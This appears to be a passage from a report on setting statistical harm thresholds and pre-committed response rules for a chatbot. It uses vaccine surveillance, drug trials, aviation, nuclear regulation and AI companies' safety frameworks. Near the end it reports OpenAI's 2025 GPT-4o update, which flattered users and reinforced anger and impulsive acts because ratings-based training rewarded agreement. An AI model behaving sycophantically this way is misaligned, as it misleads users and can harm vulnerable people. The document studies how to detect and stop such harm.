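All three rules ignore the running total. If five weeks had 15 cases each, no week would reach 16, yet a total of 75 when 50 is normal would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Checking the running total every week with an ordinary statistical test would raise the false alarm rate, because repeated looks have that effect here too. When there is no real effect, a researcher who tests accumulating data ten times, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each test, has about a 19 percent chance of finding one.

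Drug trials handle repeated looks at the data with group sequential boundaries. Researchers plan a fixed number of looks and set a stopping boundary for each, so that the total chance of crossing any of them by luck stays at 5 percent. Pocock's method applies the same standard at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts very strict and relaxes as data come in, with a boundary proportional to 1/√k at the kth look. The early strictness suits a trial, because early results rest on few patients and stopping too soon would waste the rest of the study.

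For a product already in use, speed matters more. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, point out that a slow discovery in a trial affects only the participants, while a slow discovery after release affects everybody who uses the product. US vaccine monitors, who receive new data from health records every week, therefore use a different method, the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). It compares the number of cases so far, c, with the number expected so far, μ. When c is larger than μ, the strength of the evidence is

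LLR = (μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better the best-fitting higher rate explains the count than the normal rate does. The monitors calculate a critical value before they start, based on the false alarm rate they will accept and the length of the surveillance. They raise a signal as soon as the LLR reaches that value.

A year of the chatbot corresponds to 520 expected cases. Kulldorff and Silva give critical values of 4.22 for 500 expected cases and 4.25 for 600, so the company would use about 4.23. It would then have at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in the whole year. The formula gives these thresholds for the running total:

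| After | Expected cases | Cases needed for a signal | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 21 | 110% |
| 4 weeks | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| 10 weeks | 100 | 131 | 31% |
| 26 weeks | 260 | 309 | 19% |
| 52 weeks | 520 | 588 | 13% |

The test can therefore detect a disaster in the first week and a modest increase after several months. In surveillance planned for up to 200 expected cases, Kulldorff and Silva found that the test needed an average of 9.6 expected cases to detect a doubled rate and 33 to detect a rate 1.5 times as high. At 10 expected cases a week, that is about one week and 3.3 weeks. A company that planned for a full year and checked only weekly would wait slightly longer. Even so, it would probably detect the smaller increase sooner than with the threshold of 19, and with far fewer false alarms.

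The method also has a variant for rare outcomes, such as suicides among teenage users. The basic test can raise a signal after a single case if that case comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three or four cases made the test faster on average and more likely to detect a real increase, because it allowed a lower critical value. But no variant can make up for a lack of data. If only 10 cases are expected over the whole surveillance period, the basic test misses a doubling of the rate about 31 percent of the time and an increase by half 72 percent of the time.

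These results assume the rate was high from the start, which is a more serious weakness for a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot behaves normally for 40 weeks and an update then doubles the harm. The 400 ordinary cases dilute the new ones, and the signal typically comes in the seventh week after the update instead of the first. If the update raised harm by half, the year would probably end without a signal. The company could restart the count with every new version, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. With four versions a year and a 5 percent chance for each, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year would be about 19 percent.

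The test also treats the expected number as known. If the true normal rate were 12 cases a week instead of 10, the test would typically fire after about 23 weeks, even though the chatbot had not changed. The founders of the US vaccine system had a similar problem when they tried an earlier sequential test. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* recounts that an old whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, contrary to what earlier studies had suggested. The recorded seizure rate had changed over time, most likely because data collection had improved. Statisticians have since developed a version of the test for uncertain baselines, which *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) describes. Reviewers may also reclassify old cases, but most sequential methods assume that the data behind an earlier test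 will not change, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out.

### When no harm has appeared yet

Before launch, and for rare harms long afterwards, the count of harmed people may be zero even though the risk is not. If each of n people has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that none of them is harmed is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after n cases without harm, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the risk is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule of three to surgeons who had read reports of operations with no complications. The rule works when n is above 30.

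If the company tries the chatbot on 3,000 people for a year and nobody is harmed, the yearly risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Among 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people a year. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below one in a million, the company would need to follow 3 million users for a year, find no cases, and be sure it hadn't missed any. A test before launch is unlikely to be that large, so the company still needs a threshold after launch even if early results are good.

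### How breast cancer ended a hormone trial

In the 1990s, many doctors believed that taking hormones after menopause protected women's hearts. The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme, tested this belief in a trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, who took either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo every day. The trial was due to run for about eight and a half years. Its designers hoped the hormones would reduce heart disease but feared they would increase breast cancer.

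*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how an independent board prepared to monitor the results. Statisticians invented sets of possible results, and each board member said whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be unable to decide. The statisticians then wrote a plan to match the board's judgement. The plan had been almost complete for a year when the board formally approved it in early 1998, after the first interim analysis.

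The plan set O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for reviews of the data every six months. It allowed a 10 percent chance of error for harm but only 5 percent for benefit, because the volunteers were healthy and the researchers had a duty to protect them. The board would consider stopping for harm only if one disease crossed its boundary and a "global index" of serious illnesses suggested that the hormones did more harm than good overall. Breast cancer had its own boundary, while seven other outcomes shared one error allowance, so each of the seven needed stronger evidence.

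The designers expected the hormones to take years to affect disease, so their main test gave less weight to early cases. In 1998, another trial reported that the same hormones seemed to increase heart disease in the first year, and the Initiative's data looked similar. The board asked for an unweighted test alongside the weighted one. It rejected proposals to redefine the outcomes, because changing the plan in response to the Initiative's own results would have made a false alarm more likely. In 2000 and 2001, the board had participants informed of extra heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, although none of these had crossed a boundary.

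In April 2002, an analysis found 160 cases of breast cancer in the hormone group and 116 in the slightly smaller placebo group. The Z-score, which measures a difference in units of typical chance variation, was −3.19, well past the boundary of −2.32. The global index also indicated harm. The board was not due to meet for eight weeks, so the statisticians added two more months of data. The score weakened to −2.92 but was still past the boundary. On 31 May, the board recommended stopping the trial, and the director of the institute funding the trial accepted the recommendation at the meeting. The participants received letters in mid-July.

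The evidence was far from overwhelming. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) put the increase in breast cancer at 26 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from no increase to 59 percent. Adjusting for repeated looks at the data widened the interval, which then ran from a 17 percent decrease to a 92 percent increase. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, there were 8 more breast cancers, 8 more strokes, 8 more clots in the lungs and 7 more cases of coronary heart disease, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Death rates were similar with and without the hormones. These risks are small for one woman, but a yearly risk of 8 in 10,000 would harm 80,000 of the chatbot's 100 million users each year.

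Breast cancer crossed its boundary on the weighted test but not on the unweighted one, where its score was −2.05. Stroke's weighted score of −2.33 would have just crossed the boundary for breast cancer, but the boundary for stroke was −3.25. Someone who chose the test after seeing these results could have argued for stopping or for continuing. The board had chosen years earlier, so its hopes for the hormones and its alarm at the results could not influence the choice.

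The boundaries still left room for judgement. In a companion trial of oestrogen alone, the evidence on stroke came close to its boundary in 2003 without crossing it, and the board could not agree on what to do. The institute asked a separate committee to review the results and stopped the trial in February 2004, because the hormone raised the risk of stroke and did not reduce the risk of heart disease.

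### Six clotting cases in 6.8 million doses

On 13 April 2021, two US health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, about six weeks after its authorisation. Doctors had reported six women aged 18 to 48 with a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low blood platelet count. By then, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, announced the pause "out of an abundance of caution" and did not cite a preset numerical threshold. The agencies also wanted doctors to learn how to recognise and treat the condition, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

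Six cases were strong evidence because the combination of symptoms was so unusual that almost none would have been expected, whereas six reports of a common outcome such as headache would have meant nothing. If chance alone would have produced one case, the probability of six or more would be about 6 in 10,000, and the LLR would be 5.75, above every critical value that Kulldorff and Silva list for a 5 percent error rate. The cases also resembled some in Europe after a vaccine of similar design, and nobody had reported the condition after the two mRNA vaccines on the US market.

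The pause lasted ten days while an advisory committee weighed the evidence. By the second of its two emergency meetings, reviewers had confirmed 15 cases in 7.98 million doses, a count that had risen partly because it now included clots elsewhere in the body. Three of the patients had died. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports the estimates the committee used. Resuming vaccination of all adults at half the earlier pace was expected to prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths over six months and lead to 26 clotting cases. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume, with a warning. The four who voted against said they wanted stronger language about the risk to women under 50.

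For those women, the balance was much closer. A million doses given to them would prevent about six deaths and 297 hospital admissions and cause about seven clotting cases. The committee considered restricting the vaccine by age or sex but decided to keep it available to everyone, partly because health workers were giving the single-dose vaccine to homeless people and others who were hard to reach for a second dose.

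The pause cut the share of Americans willing to take this vaccine from 49 percent to 19 percent within days. Surveys gave conflicting results on whether it also put people off other COVID-19 vaccines.

Later data make the early warning look more valuable. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports 54 cases and eight deaths among people vaccinated by the end of August 2021. Thirty-nine of the 54 patients had received the vaccine before the pause, but the agencies knew of only six of these cases when they acted, though the later count used the wider definition. The early cases also gave a misleading picture of who was at risk. Women under 50 made up 13 of the first 15 cases but only about half of the eventual total.

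The warning seems to have saved few patients. Of the 15 people who developed the condition after vaccination resumed, three died, a slightly higher proportion than before the pause. The numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but Oliver and colleagues think severe cases progressed too fast for treatment to help. In December 2021, the committee voted 15 to 0 to recommend the mRNA vaccines instead. It still considered Johnson & Johnson's vaccine better than no vaccine, but by then almost everyone had access to an mRNA vaccine.

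### When graver harm justifies weaker evidence

Both decisions took into account how serious the harm was, and there is a simple way to do this explicitly. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, H the cost of waiting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or in other words when

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance in a given week that the harm from the chatbot has doubled. If the company counts 16 or more cases, the probability of a real doubling rises to about 26 percent. If it counts 19 or more, the probability is about 64 percent. A company that considers a needless pause as bad as a week of real harm should pause only if the probability is above 50 percent, so it should wait for 19 cases. If the cases are deaths, and the company considers a week of real harm nine times as bad as a needless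 pause, a probability of 10 percent is enough and it should act at 16.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early, because a company can switch a feature back on after a needless pause but cannot bring back a user who has died. The argument also depends on whether the response is reversible. Ten days without a vaccine did relatively little direct harm, but much of the public's trust in it was gone when vaccination resumed. Pausing a chatbot might also deprive some users of help they rely on.

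Taken too far, this reasoning would justify stopping almost anything, because a tiny probability is enough to act on if H is large enough, and somebody can always imagine a catastrophe. The vaccine pause was reasonable because the evidence was specific. The patients had the same rare condition, they fell ill within two weeks of vaccination, and a similar vaccine had produced similar cases. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be several users who came to harm soon after it had encouraged them in conversation. A company with that evidence shouldn't wait for a yearly total, but a vague fear that its chatbot might be bad for people would give it much less reason to act.

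### Sequential tests for AI in use

Researchers have begun to apply sequential tests to AI systems, often using newer "anytime-valid" methods. These remain valid whenever the analyst checks the data or stops the test, so they don't need a fixed end date. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true and the bets are fair, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20.

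For the chatbot, a bet that harm has risen by half would multiply the stake by 1.5^x × e^(−5) after a week with x cases. A normal week of 10 cases would cut the stake to 39 percent of its value, while a week of 15 would nearly triple it. Three weeks of 15 cases in a row would turn $1 into about $26 and raise an alarm. But many normal weeks would shrink the stake to almost nothing, so the company would again need to restart the test from time to time.

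Much of this work detects changes in data rather than injuries. *WATCH* (2025) offers a way to detect shifts in the data reaching a deployed model. Many shifts are harmless, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that these should not trigger costly action. It also reports that nobody had yet used anytime-valid methods to judge whether the evidence for governing an AI system is sufficient. In medicine, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hypothesis tests should be the standard way to monitor AI systems, because the tests control the error rate and regulators can audit them.

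*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) comes closest to a harm threshold. It proposes running sequential tests on individual reports to find out whether a system harms some groups more than others. It suggests that similar reporting systems could reveal problems other than unfairness, but leaves open how people's incentives to report affect the data.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that regulators could demand more reporting and oversight when a class of incidents crosses a predefined threshold. It proposes workshops with regulators, companies and civil society groups to refine the thresholds. Mengesha and colleagues' method compares only two periods, so it does not control the error added by checking every week.

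No AI company appears to have published a sequential test for harm to its users. Kulldorff and Silva provide free software for calculating the critical values, but a chatbot company would struggle to get the data, because it does not receive weekly health records as the US vaccine monitors do.

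## Tying the threshold to a response and to someone who can order it

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to a piece of software, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In early December, FAA analysts estimated that without a software change, the worldwide fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life of several decades, even if 99 out of 100 crews handled the failure correctly.

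The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It had sent pilots instructions for dealing with the fault in November, and Boeing was working on a repair. On 10 March 2019, before the repair was ready, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA grounded it two days later. The public did not see the estimate until a congressional committee released it in December 2019.

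Fifteen crashes over 30 to 45 years would be one every two or three years, so FAA officials had some reason to expect a repair before the next crash. But people who want to wait can usually find a reason, and the officials who could ground the aircraft had the estimate but did not have to act on it. A company could just as easily set aside a statistical signal about its chatbot, unless it had already decided what it would do and who would give the order.

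### A ladder of responses

| Step | What the company does | When it can step down |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Looks for a cause, but changes nothing for users | It has found the cause, or good evidence that the rise was chance |
| Warn | Tells users, parents or doctors about the danger | It has removed the danger |
| Restrict | Switches off a feature or excludes a group of users | A repaired version passes tests and a small trial with the same group |
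| Roll back | Returns to an earlier version | The new version does at least as well as the old one in a side-by-side trial |
| Withdraw | Takes the product off the market | Outside testers approve a repaired version, which then returns in stages |
| Halt training | Stops making the next model | It knows what in the training caused the harm and has changed it |

Less disruptive steps need less evidence. Under the formula for weighing a needless response against a delay, a company that considers a week of real harm 49 times as bad as a needless investigation should investigate when the probability of real harm reaches 2 percent. If it considers a mistaken withdrawal three times as bad as a week of real harm, it should withdraw the product only when that probability exceeds 75 percent. The company can skip steps when the evidence is strong enough.

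The FAA's instructions to pilots were a warning. Warnings cost little, but they rely on people to make up for a faulty product, and a user whose delusions the chatbot has encouraged is poorly equipped to do that. Halting training is at the top of the ladder because it costs the company the most, but it doesn't help people using the current product. It makes sense when the harm comes from how the company makes its models, or when the model in training is itself dangerous.

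Deciding when to step down a response is difficult because once a company has withdrawn a chatbot, injuries fall to zero whether or not the repair worked. Suppose the company brings the chatbot back for 5 million of its 100 million users. If the normal rate is 10 injuries a week across all users, the company should expect two injuries in four weeks, or four if the chatbot still causes injuries at twice the normal rate. That difference is too small to show whether the repair worked. The condition for a full return therefore has to depend mainly on harmful replies, which are common enough to count in a small trial.

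A company can have the technical means to carry out these steps quickly. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to, according to its *Control Room*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI could already take down the models it serves to customers. The decision is likely to take much longer than the shutdown.

### The nuclear regulator's action matrix

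In 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced the action matrix, a table that links a power plant's results to the regulator's response. Each result gets a colour. For example, a reactor's indicator for unplanned emergency shutdowns turns from green to white above three per 7,000 hours of operation, yellow above six and red above 25. Inspectors also give each fault they find a colour, based on how much it raises the estimated yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. White starts at an increase of one in a million, yellow at 1 in 100,000 and red at 1 in 10,000.

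The colours together put the plant in one of five bands. In simplified form, they are:

| Band | Typical results | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green | Carries out routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two white | Checks that the owner has found and fixed the cause |
| 3 | One yellow, or several white in one area | Looks for similar faults elsewhere in the plant |
| 4 | One red, or several yellow | Examines the whole plant, including its management, and may order changes |
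| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Does not allow the plant to operate |

More senior officials take over as a plant's position in the matrix worsens. The NRC can depart from the matrix, but only if its top staff official approves the exception in writing. A plant's owner knows in advance what a red finding will lead to, and a bad result brings more inspectors long before anyone has to consider a shutdown. The matrix also combines different kinds of evidence. A chatbot company could colour-code its counts of harmful replies, injuries and deaths in the same way, so that two moderately bad results would trigger a stronger response than one.

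Even a good matrix can fail if it leaves out the relevant danger and the people in charge bargain over exceptions. In late 2001, the NRC's staff worried that parts of the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio might be cracked, and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December for an inspection. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the lid's steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's cooling water. The plant's indicators had been green because none of them measured corrosion of the lid. The NRC's own inspector general later concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown in large part to spare the owner expense.

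### Error budgets

Software developers who want to release new features often disagree with the engineers who keep the service running, because any release may break something. Google's solution, which many companies have copied, is the error budget. Both groups agree on a target, for example that 99.9 percent of requests should succeed over four weeks. The remaining 0.1 percent is the budget, so if the service receives a million requests in that period, up to 1,000 may fail.

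Under Google's sample policy, if a service uses up its budget, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If one incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team has to analyse what went wrong. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides. Nobody has to show that a particular release was reckless, which avoids most of the arguments that would delay a decision.

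A chatbot company could set a budget for harmful replies. If each of the 150,000 users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week has one conversation about it, that makes 600,000 conversations in four weeks. If the company allows harmful replies in at most 1 percent of them, its budget is 6,000 conversations. Suppose the usual share is 0.8 percent, or 1,200 a week, and an update raises it to 2 percent, or 3,000 a week. Three usual weeks and one week of the update would total 6,600, which is over the budget, so the company would have to stop releasing new features. Reviewers could estimate the share from a random sample of conversations.

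This would not be enough by itself. Stopping new releases leaves the harmful update in place, so the company also needs a rule for rolling it back. Google also encourages teams with budget left to release faster and take more risks. That is reasonable when a failure means a page doesn't load and somebody has to try again, but not when it means a chatbot has encouraged someone to die. The company should keep reducing harmful replies even when it is well within its budget, as HSE expects of firms whose risks are merely tolerable.

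### What AI companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed check of whether AI companies have rules like these. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how companies manage AI risks, first published it in December 2025. It scores the frameworks of the twelve companies that published one after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent for an exemplary rule. Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

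One criterion is whether the company has a clear policy to put development on hold if it cannot achieve the safeguards it requires. No company scored above 50 percent. The four that reached it were:

| Company | What it promised | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards | Any rule for withdrawing a model already in use |
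| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models, with withdrawal as a last resort | Equally firm wording for models already released |
| Meta | To stop development if its safeguards fail | Any duty to stop unless the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | A definite promise, and a test for when a risk is "material and unjustifiable" |

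The other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. The researchers found that most frameworks described pauses with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", so outsiders could not predict when a company would stop. No company scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people who try to trick the model into breaking its rules. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but they had not specified which results would make them decide against it.

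These scores rate the companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company that breaks detailed promises would still score well, and careful staff would not save a company with a short framework from a bad score. The researchers disclose that they helped G42, one of the companies, write its framework. Anthropic's 50 percent is for a policy no longer in force. A revised edition discusses the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, after it dropped its promise to pause on its own, but does not score it.

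A company could score 54 percent overall, three times the median of 18 percent, by copying the best existing provision on every criterion. But the law may push companies towards vague wording. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company is harder to fine if it writes "may" instead of "will". When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, it replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may notify" them. Its reasons are unknown, but companies have an incentive to make such changes when the law punishes broken promises without requiring any particular promise.

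### Models that a company cannot switch off

A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights it has published, because anyone may have copied the files and removed the safeguards. It can stop offering downloads and warn people, but the copies keep working, so most of the planned responses are unavailable after release. The company could compensate by running the model as a hosted service first and publishing the weights only if the harm stays below its threshold for, say, a year. The hosted period would not reveal what people might do with the model after removing its safeguards, so the company would still need to test the model's capabilities.

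Many commercial models fall between these cases because other firms host them. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that in October 2026 the two companies told a UK parliamentary committee how they would respond if the British intelligence agencies or the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned them about a dangerous model. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would investigate at once and, if it controlled the model, could stop training or releasing it. Lord Booth-Smith, for Anthropic, said it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger. Both said that whether they could switch off a model depended on who was providing it, and Duff Gordon added that OpenAI did not always control models that others offered.

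In this account, neither company defined what evidence would convince it, and OpenAI said only that it "could" stop. The problem with outside hosts is easier to solve, because a developer can require in its contracts that a host carry out a rollback or withdrawal within a day, and can rehearse it. Without such a clause, a company might keep its promise to withdraw a model while millions of people went on using it through outside hosts.

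### Who should give the order

Executives make the final decision at most AI companies. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive, or someone they appoint, decides whether to release a model and whether to accept any remaining risk. Executives can act quickly, and they know what customers would lose if a product disappeared. But they also approved the launch and are responsible for the revenue, and Staw's experiment suggests that people who made the original choice are the most likely to persist with it.

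An internal safety committee brings in expertise but may have little power. OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and members of its Safety Advisory Group, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the company's framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee reviews these decisions, and the board can reverse them. This is a stronger check than most companies have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver more than 25 percent for a board committee on risk. But the board still has to learn of a problem and choose to intervene, and the product stays on sale in the meantime.

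In drug trials, an independent monitoring board watches for harm, like the one that recommended stopping the hormone trial. Its members are mostly doctors and statisticians who do not work for the company and have no financial stake in the drug. They compare the treatment groups during the trial, and the company usually cannot see the results of these comparisons.

In 2006, such a board was monitoring Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug on which the company had spent about $800 million. On 30 November, Pfizer's chief executive told investors the drug would be one of the most important of its generation. Two days later, the board reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in a comparison group of about the same size, and recommended stopping. Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug almost immediately.

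The board could only recommend this. Companies nearly always comply, partly because doctors, ethics committees and regulators would find out if they refused. A chatbot company could ignore its board in private, so its rule would have to require publishing any recommendation the company rejected.

Independent boards have weaknesses too. The company usually chooses and pays the members. Boards meet every few months, and the hormone trial's board took several weeks to act on the April results. Unlike a drug in a trial, a chatbot may also change between meetings. A board is therefore a poor choice for urgent decisions, such as whether to switch off a feature on a Saturday night.

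It makes more sense to divide the decisions by how quickly they must be made and how much they would cost the company. Staff on duty should be able to order any step the company can easily reverse. Some of these steps can be automatic. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposed alert that would call someone on duty and automatically pause the affected training run. The board should decide on withdrawals and on halting training, where the executives' conflict of interest is greatest. It should also decide when a withdrawn product may return, since a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to declare the problem solved.

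The company also needs to settle what happens if nobody decides. When FAA officials took no further action, the 737 MAX kept flying. A rule can instead make the response take effect automatically when harm reaches the threshold, unless an executive signs a public statement explaining why it should not. Executives would still be able to stop a response that was a mistake.

### How OpenAI revised its own rules

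A company that can rewrite its own rule can also remove the part that would have applied to it. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it argued that many of the problems needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited its work on standards for tracing the origin of online content and its support for state laws on the subject, and said it would keep studying how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

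Courtney Radsch, a technology and media researcher, told Fortune that the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or to people who know little about AI. Her objection is convincing for chatbots that people confide in. Laws on labelling political videos don't protect a teenager whom a chatbot has talked out of telling his parents that he is suicidal. OpenAI can reasonably reply that this kind of harm doesn't belong in a framework for catastrophes, but moving it elsewhere would have been easier to defend if OpenAI had also set a threshold and a response there.

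In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version calls for models to minimise harm and help users make their own decisions, and that OpenAI acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect it. A company with such standards would still need to decide how many violations should make it withdraw a model.

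The 2025 revision also let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. To make such a change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

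Like measuring risk against rivals' products, this clause could let a whole industry lower its standards step by step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes this concern about several companies, and notes the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI's conditions prevent it from simply matching a rival, but OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has increased. The clause would be much safer if someone outside the company had to confirm that judgement.

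OpenAI published a list of the main changes, which is better than making them silently. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the list left out the company's reduced commitment to testing specially trained versions of its models. The list did include a decision to give safety drills lower priority, because OpenAI preferred continuous testing of its safeguards. Continuous testing may well find more flaws, but only a drill shows whether staff can carry out a withdrawal.

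In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 1 September 2026, two weeks after the company said it was rewriting the document, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached that level.

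The new version still does not appear to be public. On 28 September, OpenAI was "working on a framework" for its new training practices, and its news page, *Safety*, lists no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI explains that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. Requiring approval at each stage is better than relying on someone to call a halt. But until OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders cannot check whether it covers persuasion again or keeps the clause about rivals.

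### A complete rule for the chatbot

The company with 100 million weekly users can now write its rule. Suppose its reviewers confirm 10 deaths in a normal year, besides the usual 10 injuries a week, and an audit suggests they find only one death in four. The company's limit of 100 deaths a year would then mean 25 confirmed deaths. But if it waited for 25, it would act only about half the time when the true risk was at the limit. A threshold of 18 would raise that to about 94 percent, and only about 1 percent of normal years would reach 18 by chance.

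Suppose also that a million of the users are under 18. A yearly risk of one in a million would allow one death among them, so the first confirmed death leads to a restriction.

**General terms**

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measures | Injuries and deaths to which a harmful reply contributed, and conversations about suicide that contain a harmful reply |
| Baseline | The launch version, with 10 confirmed injuries a week and 10 confirmed deaths a year |
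| Who counts | Clinicians at an outside hospital network, who publish the totals every month |
| Board | Five independent members with fixed three-year terms and no shares in the company |
| Override | The chief executive may delay a response for seven days by publishing the reasons the same day, and only the board can extend the delay |
| Other hosts | They must carry out each response within 24 hours, and the company does not publish the weights |
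| Rehearsal | The company practises a rollback and a withdrawal twice a year |
| Revision | Changes take effect after 90 days and do not apply to cases already counted |

**Triggers and responses**

| Threshold and time window | Response | Who orders it | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 injuries in a week | Investigate within two days | Safety lead on duty | The board has a written explanation |
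| More than 6,000 conversations about suicide with a harmful reply in four weeks | Stop all releases except safety fixes | Automatic | The four-week total is back to 6,000 or less |
| 19 injuries in a week | Warn users and switch off features added in the past eight weeks, within 24 hours | Safety lead on duty | Each feature passes a trial with 1 percent of users |
| One conversation that encourages a child to carry out a suicide plan, or one confirmed death of a user under 18 in any 52 weeks | Suspend personal conversations for users under 18 within 12 hours | Safety lead on duty | Outside testers find no such failure in 3,000 difficult conversations |
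| Injuries since 1 January reach the sequential test's limit (60 after four weeks, 131 after ten, 309 after 26) | Return to the launch version within 48 hours | Head of product safety | A new version produces no more harmful replies than the launch version in a randomised trial |
| 18 deaths in any 52 weeks | Withdraw the chatbot within 14 days, unless the board publishes evidence that this would cost more lives than it saved | Board | Outside testers approve a repaired version, which returns to 1, 10 and then 50 percent of users, with a month at each stage |
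| Three rollbacks or withdrawals in 24 months, across all the company's products | Halt training of new models and stop releasing them widely | Board | The board accepts an explanation of what the failures had in common, and a new release policy |

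## When harm to users made companies change their chatbots

No AI company appears to have published a rule as complete as this invented one. Several companies changed their chatbots in 2025 and 2026 after people came to harm, and five of the best-known cases give some idea of how companies decide without such a rule. The useful questions about each case are what harm people saw, whether the company had set a threshold beforehand, what prompted its decision, how long it took, and whether it repaired the product or changed course.

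### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT now praised almost anything they wrote. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. AI researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy, and it can be dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had also fuelled users' anger, reinforced their negative emotions and urged them to act on impulse.

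Changes to the training caused the problem. OpenAI rewards a model for replies that score well on several signals, and it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so this signal, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

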